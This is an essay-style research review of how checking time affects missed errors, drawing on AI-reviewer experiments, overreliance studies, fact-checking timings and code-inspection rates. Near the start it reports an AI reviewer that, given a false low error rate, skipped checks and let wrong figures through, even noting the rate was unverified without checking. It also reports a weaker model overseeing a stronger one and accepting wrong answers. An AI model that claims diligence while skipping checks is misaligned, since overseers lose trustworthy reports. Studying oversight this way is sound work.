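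In the first part, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and used 25 wrong drafts at each level. The reviewer caught 0% of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. An exponential curve with a κ of 3.1 lookups fitted somewhat better than a straight line. The fit is rough, since the curve predicts 28%, 62% and 95% for one, three and nine lookups, but with 25 drafts per level, the differences between the predicted and observed rates could be chance. Early lookups helped more than later ones partly because the reviewer chose well. When it had only one lookup, it picked a line that exposed the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice.

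The catch rate also depended on the kind of error. Across budgets of one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, which leave a duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. All of these errors take about the same work to confirm once the reviewer looks in the right place. They differ in how easy it is to know where to look, and counting the steps needed to confirm an error doesn't measure that.

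In the second part, the reviewer chose how many lookups to make. The prompt gave it the drafter's true error rate, a time of 3 minutes per lookup, and a loss of 10 hours per missed error. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and saves time on average when the error rate is above 4.5%. The model predicts that effort rises gradually with the error rate, but 96% of the 120 reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At a 2% error rate, three in four reviews used none. At 5%, just over half used all nine, and from 10% upwards all of them did. Lijo estimates that at 5%, a single lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with using none or all nine.

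Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, once with that rate in the prompt and once with a false rate of 3%. With the correct rate, no wrong figure got through. With the false rate, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine of the twelve wrong drafts (22.5% of all drafts) went out with a wrong figure, a false positive rate of 75%. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified but checked nothing.

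In this comparison, the reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times it looked at a line exposing the error, and missed errors only when it never looked at such a line. This fits the idea that errors survive because checking them takes effort. But errors are easy to recognize in this task, since a wrong figure plainly differs from the one in the statement. The prompt also stated the reviewer's costs, so choosing by them may only show that it follows instructions. The results are not direct evidence about people.

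### How people weigh the cost of checking

The best evidence on people comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy alone in pilot tests. The researchers measured the false positive rate, which they call overreliance.

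They varied the effort needed to check the AI's answer in two ways. They used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 cells, and they changed how much of the AI's solution participants saw. Some participants saw only the suggested exit and had to solve the maze to check it. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

With only a suggestion to go on, people accepted far more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. But bigger mazes are also harder to solve correctly for someone who tries, so this comparison doesn't isolate the work of checking. A better comparison is between people who saw only the suggested exit and people who also saw a highlighted path, because the maze and the suggestion stay the same and only the work of checking changes. In the hardest mazes, the highlighted path reduced overreliance by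 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this scale is log-odds, as the size of the numbers suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong exit fell by a factor of about 5.7, which would lower a 50% rate to 15%. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes.

The form of the explanation mattered too. A second study gave the path in words ("left, up, right"), so people had to trace it on the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted path and about as many as with no explanation. In a small third study, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

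The fourth study varied the benefit of checking. Its 114 participants worked on the hardest mazes and earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher, a difference of 0.93 on the model's scale. In the fifth study, 76 people chose between a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and one with an explanation for fewer credits. They would give up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written ones.

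These studies support the first link. People missed more errors when checking took more work, even without time pressure, and missed fewer when accuracy paid better. But Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort of checking by design and did not report how long each check took, so we can't tell from the results how much the miss rate rises with each additional minute. Mazes are also unusual because anyone can see the flaw in a wrong path.

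In two earlier studies, the same team asked people to check answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph as the easy condition and five as the hard one. They saw no large effect and stopped early. At least 7 of 17 participants in one study, and 17 of 57 in the other, wrote that they had skimmed or searched the long passages. Five times as much text did not take five times as much work, because people could look for key words. The length of a source is therefore a poor measure of checking time when the claim is a date, but a better one when the claim is about what a forty-page report concludes.

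Later work suggests that checks that take less time and effort are not always better. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people more efficient but led them to accept answers that were convincingly wrong. These people may have checked whether the explanation made sense, which is quick, and not whether the claim was true. In the mazes, checking the explanation was the same as checking the claim.

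Lijo also discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), who gave consultants a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also got an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Over-trust would make consultants faster and more often wrong, but so would low stakes, and Lijo notes that the published data can't separate the two explanations.

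### Where the exponential curve fails

The exponential curve describes a search that can go on forever and never becomes more systematic, but real searches often end. If a contradiction is equally likely to be on any page of the bridge report, and the rater reads all forty pages once at two minutes a page, the chance of having reached it rises in a straight line to 100% at eighty minutes. An exponential curve with the same mean of forty minutes gives only 86% at that point. At three minutes, the straight line gives 4% and the exponential curve 7%, so a hurried rater will very likely miss the contradiction under either. A limit on the search therefore makes little difference when time is short. Once the rater has enough time to read the whole source, checking time no longer predicts whether they catch the error.

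The order of the search also affects how much time and effort it takes. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, notes that an organised search is more likely to succeed than a random one. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example based on the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover until there is enough evidence to accept a claim. In their version, a person checks a language model's output by asking a limited number of questions.

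Consider a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. The organiser picks requirements at random and carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, each check has a 0.9% chance of exposing it, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. If only one check in five is random and the rest follow up on the conversation, reaching the same 5% risk takes 1,663 checks. Going through the list once takes 100 checks and shows for certain whether the schedule meets every requirement, provided the organiser makes no mistakes.

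The number of questions needed to check the same claim thus varies more than threefold between two sensible methods. If the organiser can ask only 20 questions, however, the method hardly matters. The organiser misses the conflict 83% of the time with random picks and 82% when avoiding repeats. When checking is tightly limited, the chance of success in the first few steps predicts missed errors better than the effort required for a complete check.

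More checks also mean more false alarms, which Lijo's model leaves out. An organiser who makes mistakes may reject a good schedule, and each additional check is another chance to do so. Zhang and colleagues compare one full check of a matrix multiplication with five partial checks that together take the same effort. Under their assumptions, the five partial checks reduce the risk of accepting a wrong result from 6.2% to 3.3%, but the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a correct one falls from 94% to 91%. Those assumptions include how reliably people carry out such checks, which nobody has yet tested.

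Several errors in one answer cause a different problem when raters judge the answer as a whole. Suppose an answer contains a wrong date with a κ of one minute and a wrong causal claim with a κ of ten. A rater who looks for both at once for three minutes, and rejects the answer on finding either, accepts it only 4% of the time. If training then teaches the model to get dates right, the same rater accepts an answer with the same causal error 74% of the time. The causal claim takes as long to check as before, but the answer no longer contains the easy error that usually got it rejected.

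Whether a rater has enough time to check a claim also depends on how much else is in the answer. A rater who divides three minutes equally among five claims has 36 seconds for each, and misses 55% of errors that have a κ of one minute. Checking times measured on single claims therefore predict missed errors well only if researchers also know how raters divide their time.

Ranking two kinds of claim by mean finding time can give the wrong order for how many errors a short check misses, because that also depends on the shape of the curve. The exponential curve assumes that the chance of finding a remaining error in the next minute never changes. That chance may fall over time if some errors are obvious and the rest are well hidden, or rise if a checker has to understand a report before noticing what is wrong. Both cases are commonly described with the Weibull curve, 1 − exp(−(V/λ)^k), where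 V is checking time, λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. With λ at ten minutes and k at 0.5, the chance falls over time. The mean finding time is 20 minutes, and a checker misses 58% of errors in three minutes. With λ unchanged and k at 2, the chance rises. The mean is only 8.9 minutes, but the checker misses 91% of errors in three minutes.

The search theorist de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others, and solved the problem of dividing search effort without assuming any particular curve. Lijo tried Weibull curves with both of these shapes. The formula for the best checking time no longer held, but over-trust never made checking slower or reduced missed errors in 12 comparisons. The finding about over-trust is therefore better supported than any particular number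 of minutes.

The most serious failure occurs when a checker sees an error but does not recognise it. The U.S. Coast Guard guide separates detecting an object from recognising it as the one sought. The International Ice Patrol's radar picks up ships as well as icebergs, and operators have to tell them apart by course and speed. Similarly, a rater can read the sentence on page 31 that contradicts the summary and not realise that it does. If checkers can recognise only 60% of errors of some kind, the detection curve levels off at 60%, and they miss at least 40% however long they check. With a κ of one minute for the errors they can recognise, they miss 43% in three minutes. In the same time, they would miss only 37% of errors that are fully recognisable but have a κ of three minutes.

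Some AI checkers seem to have this problem. In simulations reported by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to difficult exam questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong first answers and 67% of the right ones without change. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder answers. If so, letting it ask more questions would not have helped, and the number of questions it asked would be a poor guide to which of the accepted answers were wrong.

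## How long fact-checking takes

The third link of the argument, that the time and effort of checking predict where missed errors lie, requires them to differ more between kinds of claim than within them. If one claim about an official statistic takes five minutes to check and another takes five hours, knowing that a claim is about a statistic does little to predict how long it will take to check. Professional fact-checkers and the people who label claims for research datasets have checked many thousands of claims, so their working times may show such differences. For professionals, though, most published figures are estimates.

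### Where the figures for professionals come from

*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) reports that a professional can take between 15 minutes and one day to check a single claim, citing *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking*, a 2015 symposium paper by Naeemul Hassan and colleagues. The estimate also appears as "less than one hour to a few days", again attributed to a 2015 paper by Hassan. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) gives about one day, citing an earlier paper from the same project. That figure covers researching and writing a typical article, so it is longer than the time needed to reach a verdict.

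The symposium paper probably doesn't contain a timing study, since Poynter (2015), a journalism institute, reported that it called on computer scientists and journalists to work together and presented ClaimBuster, a program that picks out sentences worth checking. Co-author Bill Adair had founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the range may well reflect newsroom experience. Hassan, Li and Tremayne mention only "a good amount of time" in another paper from the same year, *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*. Hassan and colleagues add in their poster that journalists spend hours going through documents to identify claims, but that is time spent choosing what to check.

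Interviews with fact-checkers have revealed more about what the work involves than how long it takes. Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), a report that Facebook funded, draws on interviews of about 90 minutes with fact-checkers around the world. Most of the durations it gives for research and review are time spent waiting. Africa Check's Senegal office might wait a week or two for an institution to reply, and late replies sometimes held up the Mexican site Animal Político for over a month. The Senegal office also described identifying the source of a claim as "50% of the work", though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

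*Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight people at Full Fact and a British news organisation. The researchers had planned to observe fact-checkers at work, moment by moment, but the pandemic made that impossible. Direct observation could have provided more reliable timings, because people are poor judges of how long their own work takes.

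Publication dates don't show how long checking takes either, because the time before publication includes delays as well as work. In Full Fact's *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*, one of its journalists explains that a fact-checker can be writing up to five pieces at once, and that each goes back and forth with a reviewer and then a subeditor.

The same problem affects comparisons between professional and community fact-checking, in which ordinary users of a platform write and rate corrections. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies, 13 of them about X's Community Notes or its predecessor, and concludes that community systems are faster and can handle more posts, while people generally trust professionals more. But speed here means how soon a note is ready and how many posts the system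 covers. If three contributors each spend ten minutes on a post at the same time, the note is ready in ten minutes but has taken thirty minutes of work. Some work also produces no visible correction, because many notes never get enough support from contributors with different views to appear.

### Which stages belong to verification

A professional fact-check starts with choosing a claim. Editors interviewed by Procter and colleagues consider how far a claim has spread, how much harm it could do and whether a fact-check would draw more attention to it. Teams often choose a claim and work out exactly what it means in the same morning discussion, but only the second task helps establish whether the claim is true.

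Verification includes both finding evidence and asking experts. Procter and colleagues identify finding evidence as the stage where effort escalates. A Full Fact interviewee told them that there are many sources to sift through even when the broad topic is clear. Asking an expert also takes working time, because the fact-checker has to find the right person, put the question and understand the answer.

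Writing up a fact-check is mostly communication. The experienced fact-checkers quoted in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) want an article to explain where a claim came from and why it was worth checking, which a rater of AI answers never has to do. A fact-checker in Kazakhstan estimated that, once the research was finished, writing an article took half an hour and editing and publishing it took another half hour.

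Including that hour would make claims look more alike than they are. Suppose one claim takes 15 minutes to verify and another takes seven hours, which is 28 times as long. Adding an hour of writing and publishing to each gives 75 minutes and eight hours, which is only 6.4 times as long. Researchers who compare claims using professional fact-checkers' times therefore need to subtract the time spent on the article.

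Every organisation in Full Fact's report had at least one other editor check the evidence, argument, prose and political balance. One had up to six layers of editing, and another required at least four editors to approve a draft. This review counts as a second check when an editor looks for holes in the evidence, but not when they shorten sentences. Time spent on second checks matters when comparing professionals with a single rater, because several people produce the published verdict.

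### Timed checks of single claims

Researchers who build datasets have better records, because they pay people to check one claim at a time. Fan and colleagues gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 500 claims that professionals had already checked. The workers could search the web but not known fact-checking sites. They decided whether each claim was true, false or in between, and wrote at least 20 words to justify the verdict. They took 8.8 minutes on average, measured from when the task loaded to when they submitted it.

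Graduate students who volunteered to do the same task on 100 of the claims took about twice as long. Their verdicts also agreed with the professionals' more often, and Fan and colleagues think the students' thoroughness probably contributed. This fits the first link, since people who spent more time missed less, but the students may also have been better at checking.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) timed a task much closer to rating a chatbot. They asked eleven language models questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and used another model to split the answers into single claims. Three professional annotators then each judged every claim. The 5,856 annotations took 294 person-hours, or about three minutes per annotation and nine per claim, and cost about $7.50 per claim.

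Before the annotators began, a language model wrote a search query for each claim, and software selected up to ten web pages from a list of approved sites. The annotators then read the question, the answer and these pages, judged the claim, rated its importance to the question and recorded the passage they relied on. The three minutes therefore exclude the time spent isolating the claim and finding candidate pages.

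The recorded times also include checks that did not settle the claim. The final label was "not enough information" for 29% of claims, although nearly all claims came with pages to read. For these, the recorded time is how long annotators searched before giving up, and a full check with other sources might have taken far longer. When one annotator found evidence and the others did not, Niwa and colleagues normally kept the verdict that had evidence. Some gold labels therefore depended on three people looking, and three minutes from one person would not have been enough.

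Other annotation figures are harder to interpret. *MUCH* (2025), a dataset of claims from AI answers in several languages, reports that people labelled roughly 350 claims an hour, or about ten seconds each. That is too short for a new web search, but it may be enough if the annotator already knows the answer, or reads one source and compares several claims with it. A sample of 100 answers contained 511 claims, so at this rate an average answer took less than a minute.

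*Annotation Tool and Dataset for Fact-Checking Podcasts* (2025) gives only a typical upper limit of 30 minutes per small task. The work included writing search queries, assessing the retrieved documents and giving verdicts. In *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), annotators took 20 to 25 minutes to clean one entry from a set of PolitiFact's fact-checks. PolitiFact had already reached a verdict on each of these claims, so the annotators were preparing data rather than checking claims. They took more than twice as long per entry as Fan and colleagues' crowdworkers took to check a claim, so treating their time as checking time would badly overestimate how long checking takes.

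### Readers checking an article

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 readers as they checked an article about the film industry, which came with a dataset of 1,724 films. The researchers had written six claims into the article. They labelled three correct, two misleading and one impossible to settle with the data. Readers chose which of these claims or other sentences to check, and could use a table, a chart builder, an AI chat and a tool that produced an automatic verdict.

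Sessions lasted 24.3 minutes on average and produced 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. Checking took less time than that, because the sessions also included reading the article, picking out claims and investigating some that never received a verdict. Readers also had to explain their thinking aloud, which probably slowed them down. They spent an average of 34 seconds on the verdict itself, about a seventh of the four minutes.

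| Study | Checkers and their evidence | Average time per verdict | Other work in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Crowdworkers with web search | 8.8 minutes | Writing a justification |
| Fan and colleagues | Student volunteers with web search | About twice as long | Writing a justification |
| Niwa and colleagues | Professional annotators with up to ten selected pages | About 3 minutes | Rating importance, recording a passage |
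| Thinh and colleagues | Readers with a dataset and AI tools | About 4 minutes | Reading, choosing claims, thinking aloud |

The averages in the table suggest that having the evidence at hand saves several minutes, but the studies also used different kinds of claims. Fan and colleagues used claims that professionals had considered worth a full fact-check, while Niwa and colleagues used every checkable claim in a chatbot's answer, 65% of which were supplementary details. Many such details are probably easier to check than a politician's disputed statement, even for someone who has to search.

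The film study also shows that readers can miss an error after finding the right evidence. Readers agreed with the researchers in 42 of 45 verdicts on the three correct claims, but in only 15 of 29 on the two misleading ones, where most of the other verdicts accepted the claim. Most of these mistakes involved one claim, which correctly stated that dramas have the highest average rating but then concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. A reader can confirm the average with one chart, but more time charting would not help a reader who doesn't notice that the conclusion goes beyond it. Thinh and colleagues do not report times for each claim, so their results can't show whether the misjudged claims took longer.

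### What makes a claim slow to check

Scattered evidence is the best-documented cause of long checking times. Niwa and colleagues' annotators used 667 of 10,011 different candidate pages as evidence, about one in fifteen. Niwa and colleagues also gave the same kind of task to six language models, which were less accurate when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. This result measures accuracy rather than time, but it also suggests that scattered evidence makes checking harder. When Fan and colleagues gave crowdworkers a short brief with background on the claim, the average checking time fell from 8.8 minutes to around seven.

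Missing data can make a check take months or cause it to end too early. Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* and found that official information in some countries is unavailable, hard to obtain or out of date. Full Fact describes a case in which the Brazilian site Aos Fatos checked whether an actress who had been appointed to a government post was also receiving a pension. Aos Fatos did not find her name in a ministry's database and published its fact-check. The database was incomplete, and Aos Fatos had to remove the article and apologise. The lookup may have been quick, in which case the time it took would have made the claim seem easier to check than it was.

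Vague wording gives fact-checkers extra work before they start looking for evidence. Procter and colleagues describe an author who wrote that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus from spreading. That is true if it means that vaccination doesn't prevent every infection, but false if it means that vaccination makes no difference to the spread. The fact-checker had to use the rest of the article to decide that the author meant the false version, and said that the team has many detailed conversations like this. The interviews don't show how long these conversations take.

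Calculation probably adds to checking time as well, but the evidence is thin. Thinh and colleagues designed some claims that readers could settle by filtering the data and others that required comparing groups or computing a correlation. Several readers split a sentence into parts before testing it, and some debated whether to use a mean or a median. Without times for each claim, we can't tell how many minutes this added. The form of the data can matter more than the arithmetic. Fact-checkers in Nigeria and the Philippines told Full Fact that they had received PDFs thousands of pages long, from which it is hard to extract any numbers.

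A claim that requires specialist knowledge takes longer to check if the checker has to consult an expert, which depends partly on who is checking. Full Fact's team may check a claim about poverty statistics without outside help but call an expert on a less familiar topic. At the news organisation that Procter and colleagues studied, journalists consulted experts by default to protect its reputation for impartiality. The same claim could therefore take longer to check there for reasons unrelated to its difficulty.

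Earlier work can make a hard claim quick to check. One fact-checker heard a television presenter say that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated, and already knew from a recent article that the figure was about 36%. Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* describes similar preparation for live debates. During an election campaign, more than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers built up a shared document of earlier verdicts and sources. A team of four to ten people can then answer a repeated claim almost at once during a debate, but timing only that answer would leave out most of the work.

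### Variation within and between types of claim

The more claims of one type vary in checking time, the more the types have to differ for type to be a good proxy for a single claim's checking time. Suppose that about two thirds of the claims of each type take between half and twice the typical time for that type, and that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If the slower type typically takes twice as long as the faster one, a random claim of the slower type takes longer than a random claim of the faster type 76% of the time. If it typically takes eight times as long, this rises to 98%. Type would therefore be a weak proxy at a twofold difference and a good one at an eightfold difference.

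The variation within a type could easily be this large. In the film study, readers had the same article, data and tools, but their average times ranged from 2.4 minutes per verdict (eleven verdicts in 26 minutes) to 6.8 (four in 27). Some of that spread comes from the readers and some from the claims they chose. Times for single claims almost certainly vary more, because each average covers at least four verdicts.

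The time professional checks take varies even more within some types of claim. In Britain, a fact-checker can often download an official statistic in a usable format, but in the Philippines, Rappler waited months for a list of the government's building projects and still did not receive their start and end dates. Both checks concern official figures, so sorting claims by topic would group them together. It is probably better to sort claims by where the evidence is and whether the checker already has it.

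The differences between types are harder to estimate. Average times run from about ten seconds in *MUCH* to roughly 18 minutes for Fan and colleagues' student volunteers, about a hundred times as long, but the people, the evidence and the task all change along with the claims. Estimates for professionals range from 15 minutes to a day, a factor of 32 if the day is eight hours, but they may include time spent writing. These studies report averages for whole sets of claims, not times for different types checked by the same people. The difference in time between looking up a date and reconstructing unpublished data is plausibly far larger than the variation within either type. For the many claims in between, such as two ordinary sentences in a chatbot's answer, the published times do not show that type predicts how long checking takes.

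## How reading speed affects the errors found in code review

Code reviewers have measured their effort for fifty years, usually in lines read per hour. These records only partly support the argument's first step, which connects time budgets to missed errors, because they show how many errors reviewers find at different speeds but not which ones faster reviewers miss.

### Formal inspection and the review of changes

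Most of the early figures come from formal inspection, a method developed at IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes it in detail. An inspection team has about four members: a moderator who runs the process, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. After an overview meeting, each member studies the material alone. The team then meets, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the work so the team covers every piece of logic at least once. The moderator notes each error, and the team moves on without looking for a solution. Afterwards the coder fixes the errors, and the moderator makes sure they are all resolved.

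For operating systems and similar programs, Fagan suggested planning on 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At these rates, four people spend about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines, not counting time to fix errors. Lines per hour was convenient because a manager could count the lines before an inspection and book the hours. Fagan offered these rates as a starting point for schedules and did not derive them from how many errors people find at each speed.

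Fagan also limited sessions to two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) combines this limit with the usual length of a program module, 200 to 400 lines, to get a rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour. This familiar recommendation therefore depends partly on how soon people tire and how long modules usually are.

One of Fagan's own examples far exceeded the recommended speed. At the insurer Aetna, three to five people inspected a business program of 4,439 statements. They prepared for the code inspection at 709 statements an hour and held the meeting at 539, or less than seven seconds per statement. The design and code inspections together still found 82% of the errors that anyone discovered up to six months after release. That percentage leaves out errors nobody noticed, and it doesn't separate the code inspection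 from the design inspection. Even so, it suggests that a good speed for one kind of program can be needlessly slow for another.

About half the errors in the Aetna inspections were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. Lines per hour is an awkward measure for omissions, because a reviewer can spend 24 seconds on every line and still not notice that one is missing. To find an omission, the reviewer has to work out what the program should do, and the time this takes can't be assigned to any particular line.

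According to *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, tight schedules made it easy for companies to skip inspections, while most large open-source projects adopted a form of peer review. Code review today is usually lighter than inspection. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) quotes a definition of it as informal, regular and based on a software tool, but adds that many teams have since introduced checklists and rules. The tool shows reviewers a colleague's proposed changes, which they comment on, approve or reject.

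Gullstrand Heander and colleagues watched ten developers at one company carry out 34 reviews while thinking aloud. The developers worked out what each change was for before analysing the code. Reviewers often also have to consult bug reports, documentation and test results. If a three-line change takes twenty minutes to review this way, the reviewer's speed is nine lines an hour, which is a poor measure of how carefully they read those lines.

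### The classic reading rates

The most striking figures come from Russell (1991), in *Experience with Inspection in Ultralarge-Scale Developments*, which draws on a 1988 study of inspections covering 2.5 million lines at Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory. Panko gives Russell's speeds and the share of lines in which inspectors found an error. The other two columns follow from them by arithmetic:

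| Lines per hour | Seconds per line | Lines with an error found | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| 450 | 8 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| 750 | 4.8 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

On 1,000 lines of code, the slow inspectors spent 6.7 hours and found 37 errors, while the fast ones spent 1.3 hours and found 8. If the code was equally good, the fast inspectors missed at least 29 errors. But both groups found about six errors per hour, so an additional hour turned up about as many errors at either speed.

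If detection follows the exponential curve, steady returns like these mean that most errors are still hidden, because returns fall as fewer errors remain to be found. The figures are too coarse to show how many remain. Fitting the curve to the rates at 150 and 450 lines an hour implies errors in about 8% of lines, and the slowest inspectors found just under half of those errors. Fitting it to the rates at 150 and 750 lines an hour implies errors in about 21% of lines, of which the same inspectors found 18%.

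Both estimates look high, since Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, cite four large studies of real software with average error rates between 1.5% and 2.6% of lines. If the exponential curve applies, Russell's inspectors were far from finding every error. But these three rates don't establish that it applies, because inspectors who go through a program once, in order, could instead find errors at a steady rate until they had found nearly all of them.

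Panko cites a second set of rates that seem to support Russell's, but they appear to be a misreading of data on module size, and so are not evidence about reading speed. According to Panko, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour, 1.2% at 150 and 0.6% at 200. Panko attributes these rates to Basili and Perricone (1982), *Software Errors and Complexity*. Basili and Perricone studied records of changes made while a team developed satellite software, and grouped the errors by the size of the module. Malaiya (2000) reproduces their data: 16 errors per 1,000 lines in modules of up to 50 lines, 12.4 in the group that ends at 150 lines, and 6.4 in the largest modules, of which there were only three. Panko's percentages match these figures after rounding, but are listed by lines per hour instead of lines per module.

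They do cast doubt on another common rule, which is to review only a little code at a time. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* presents a study by a seller of review software, in which reviewers found far fewer errors per line once a review covered more than 200 lines. Tired or hurried reviewers would produce that pattern, but so would small modules that contain more errors per line, as they did in Basili and Perricone's data.

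Two other sources that Panko cites do concern speed. Ebenau and Strauss reported errors in 2.0% of lines for "non-hasty" inspections and 1.3% for "hasty" ones, without giving the speeds. Weller compared teams of three and four people that prepared at below or above 200 lines an hour:

| Team | Under 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or more |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Four people | 3.1% | 2.5% |

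Faster teams of three found errors in half as many lines as slower teams of three, but faster teams of four found errors in only about a fifth fewer lines than slower teams of four. Fast teams of four did as well as slow teams of three, so a fourth reader may partly make up for faster reading.

But adding readers has limits. Panko describes an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals found 23% of seeded errors and teams of three found 44%. If each person had independently had a 23% chance of finding each error, three people would have found 54%. In Panko's own experiment with spreadsheets, individuals found 63% and teams of three found 83%, compared with the 95% expected from independent searches. The shortfall probably means that some errors are hard for everyone to find, as the first link requires, though problems with teamwork could also contribute.

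### Personal review and peer inspection

The records above show how many errors inspectors found, but not what share of all errors they caught. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, estimates that share, called the yield, for 35 projects at three organisations. The developers logged their time and every error they removed, so Nichols could count how many errors got past each step and were found later. Programmers read their own code in personal review, and colleagues read it in peer inspection.

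| Organisation | Personal review | Peer inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A (avionics) | 709 lines an hour, 14% yield | 214 lines an hour, 68% yield |
| B (business intelligence) | 332 lines an hour, 25% yield | 64 lines an hour, 65% yield |
| C (design automation) | 126 lines an hour, 24% yield | 161 lines an hour, 37% yield |

Organisation A's two reviews differ in more than speed, so speed alone can't explain the difference in the errors they found. Authors reviewed their own code first, and colleagues reviewed it after this personal review had removed some errors. Developers also ran a static analysis tool, a program that looks for errors in code without running it, at around the time of their personal review, and the errors it found were logged as part of that review. The speeds may not be comparable either, because they are calculated from the time that individual developers logged. If three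 inspectors each read the same code at 640 lines an hour and all logged their time, the result would be about 213 lines per hour of effort.

The difference in speed also seems too small to explain the whole gap. The inspectors spent 3.3 times as long per line as the authors did. If yield rose in proportion to time, it would go from 14% to 46%, and on an exponential curve it would reach only 39%. The rest of the rise to 68% would have to come from something else, such as a colleague noticing what the author takes for granted.

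At organisation C the faster review had the higher yield. The Software Engineering Institute (2018) compared projects at organisation B in a longer report on the same data. Projects whose programmers reviewed their own code faster tended to have slightly higher yields, but speed accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in yield. By contrast, a project's yield in personal review accounted for 77.5% of the variation in its yield in peer inspection. Some teams were better at finding errors, or had errors that were easier to find. These are averages for a small number of projects, and the institute did not examine individual programmers, so the averages could still hide an effect of speed.

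### Whether reading faster causes missed errors

Reviewers chose their own speed in nearly all of these records, and they may have read faster when the code was simple or clean. Faster reviewers would then find fewer errors per line even if they missed no more than slower ones. At organisation B, the median review speed was 165 lines an hour in the projects where static analysis found the most errors and 359 in the others. Flawed code may have slowed the reviewers down, or careful teams may have both read slowly and used their tools well.

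Errors can also slow a review directly, because people stop to discuss and record them. Suppose that reading took no time and each error took ten minutes to deal with. Inspecting 1,000 lines would then take 6.2 hours if they contained 37 errors and 1.3 hours if they contained 8. Russell's inspectors took 6.7 and 1.3 hours. This can't be the whole explanation, because reading does take time and ten minutes is a long time to spend noting an error under Fagan's rules. But it fits the steady rate of six errors an hour about as well as a detection curve does.

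Lines per hour has a further weakness when researchers compare it with errors per line, because the number of lines appears in both. Suppose a reviewer spends one hour on 150 lines of dense calculation and another on 600 lines of mostly routine declarations, and finds six errors each time. The speed rises from 150 to 600 lines an hour, and the errors found fall from four to one per 100 lines. The reviewer was equally careful both times, but the routine lines raised the speed and lowered the errors per line.

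In a blog post, Conley quotes a study by a seller of review software, which found that in reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, the number of errors found per line was below average in 87% of cases. Conley also reports that the number of errors found per hour was constant across reviews, but doubts this because one would expect code quality and the reviewer's experience to affect it. If the number per hour is constant, the number per line must fall as speed rises, whatever the reason for the speed.

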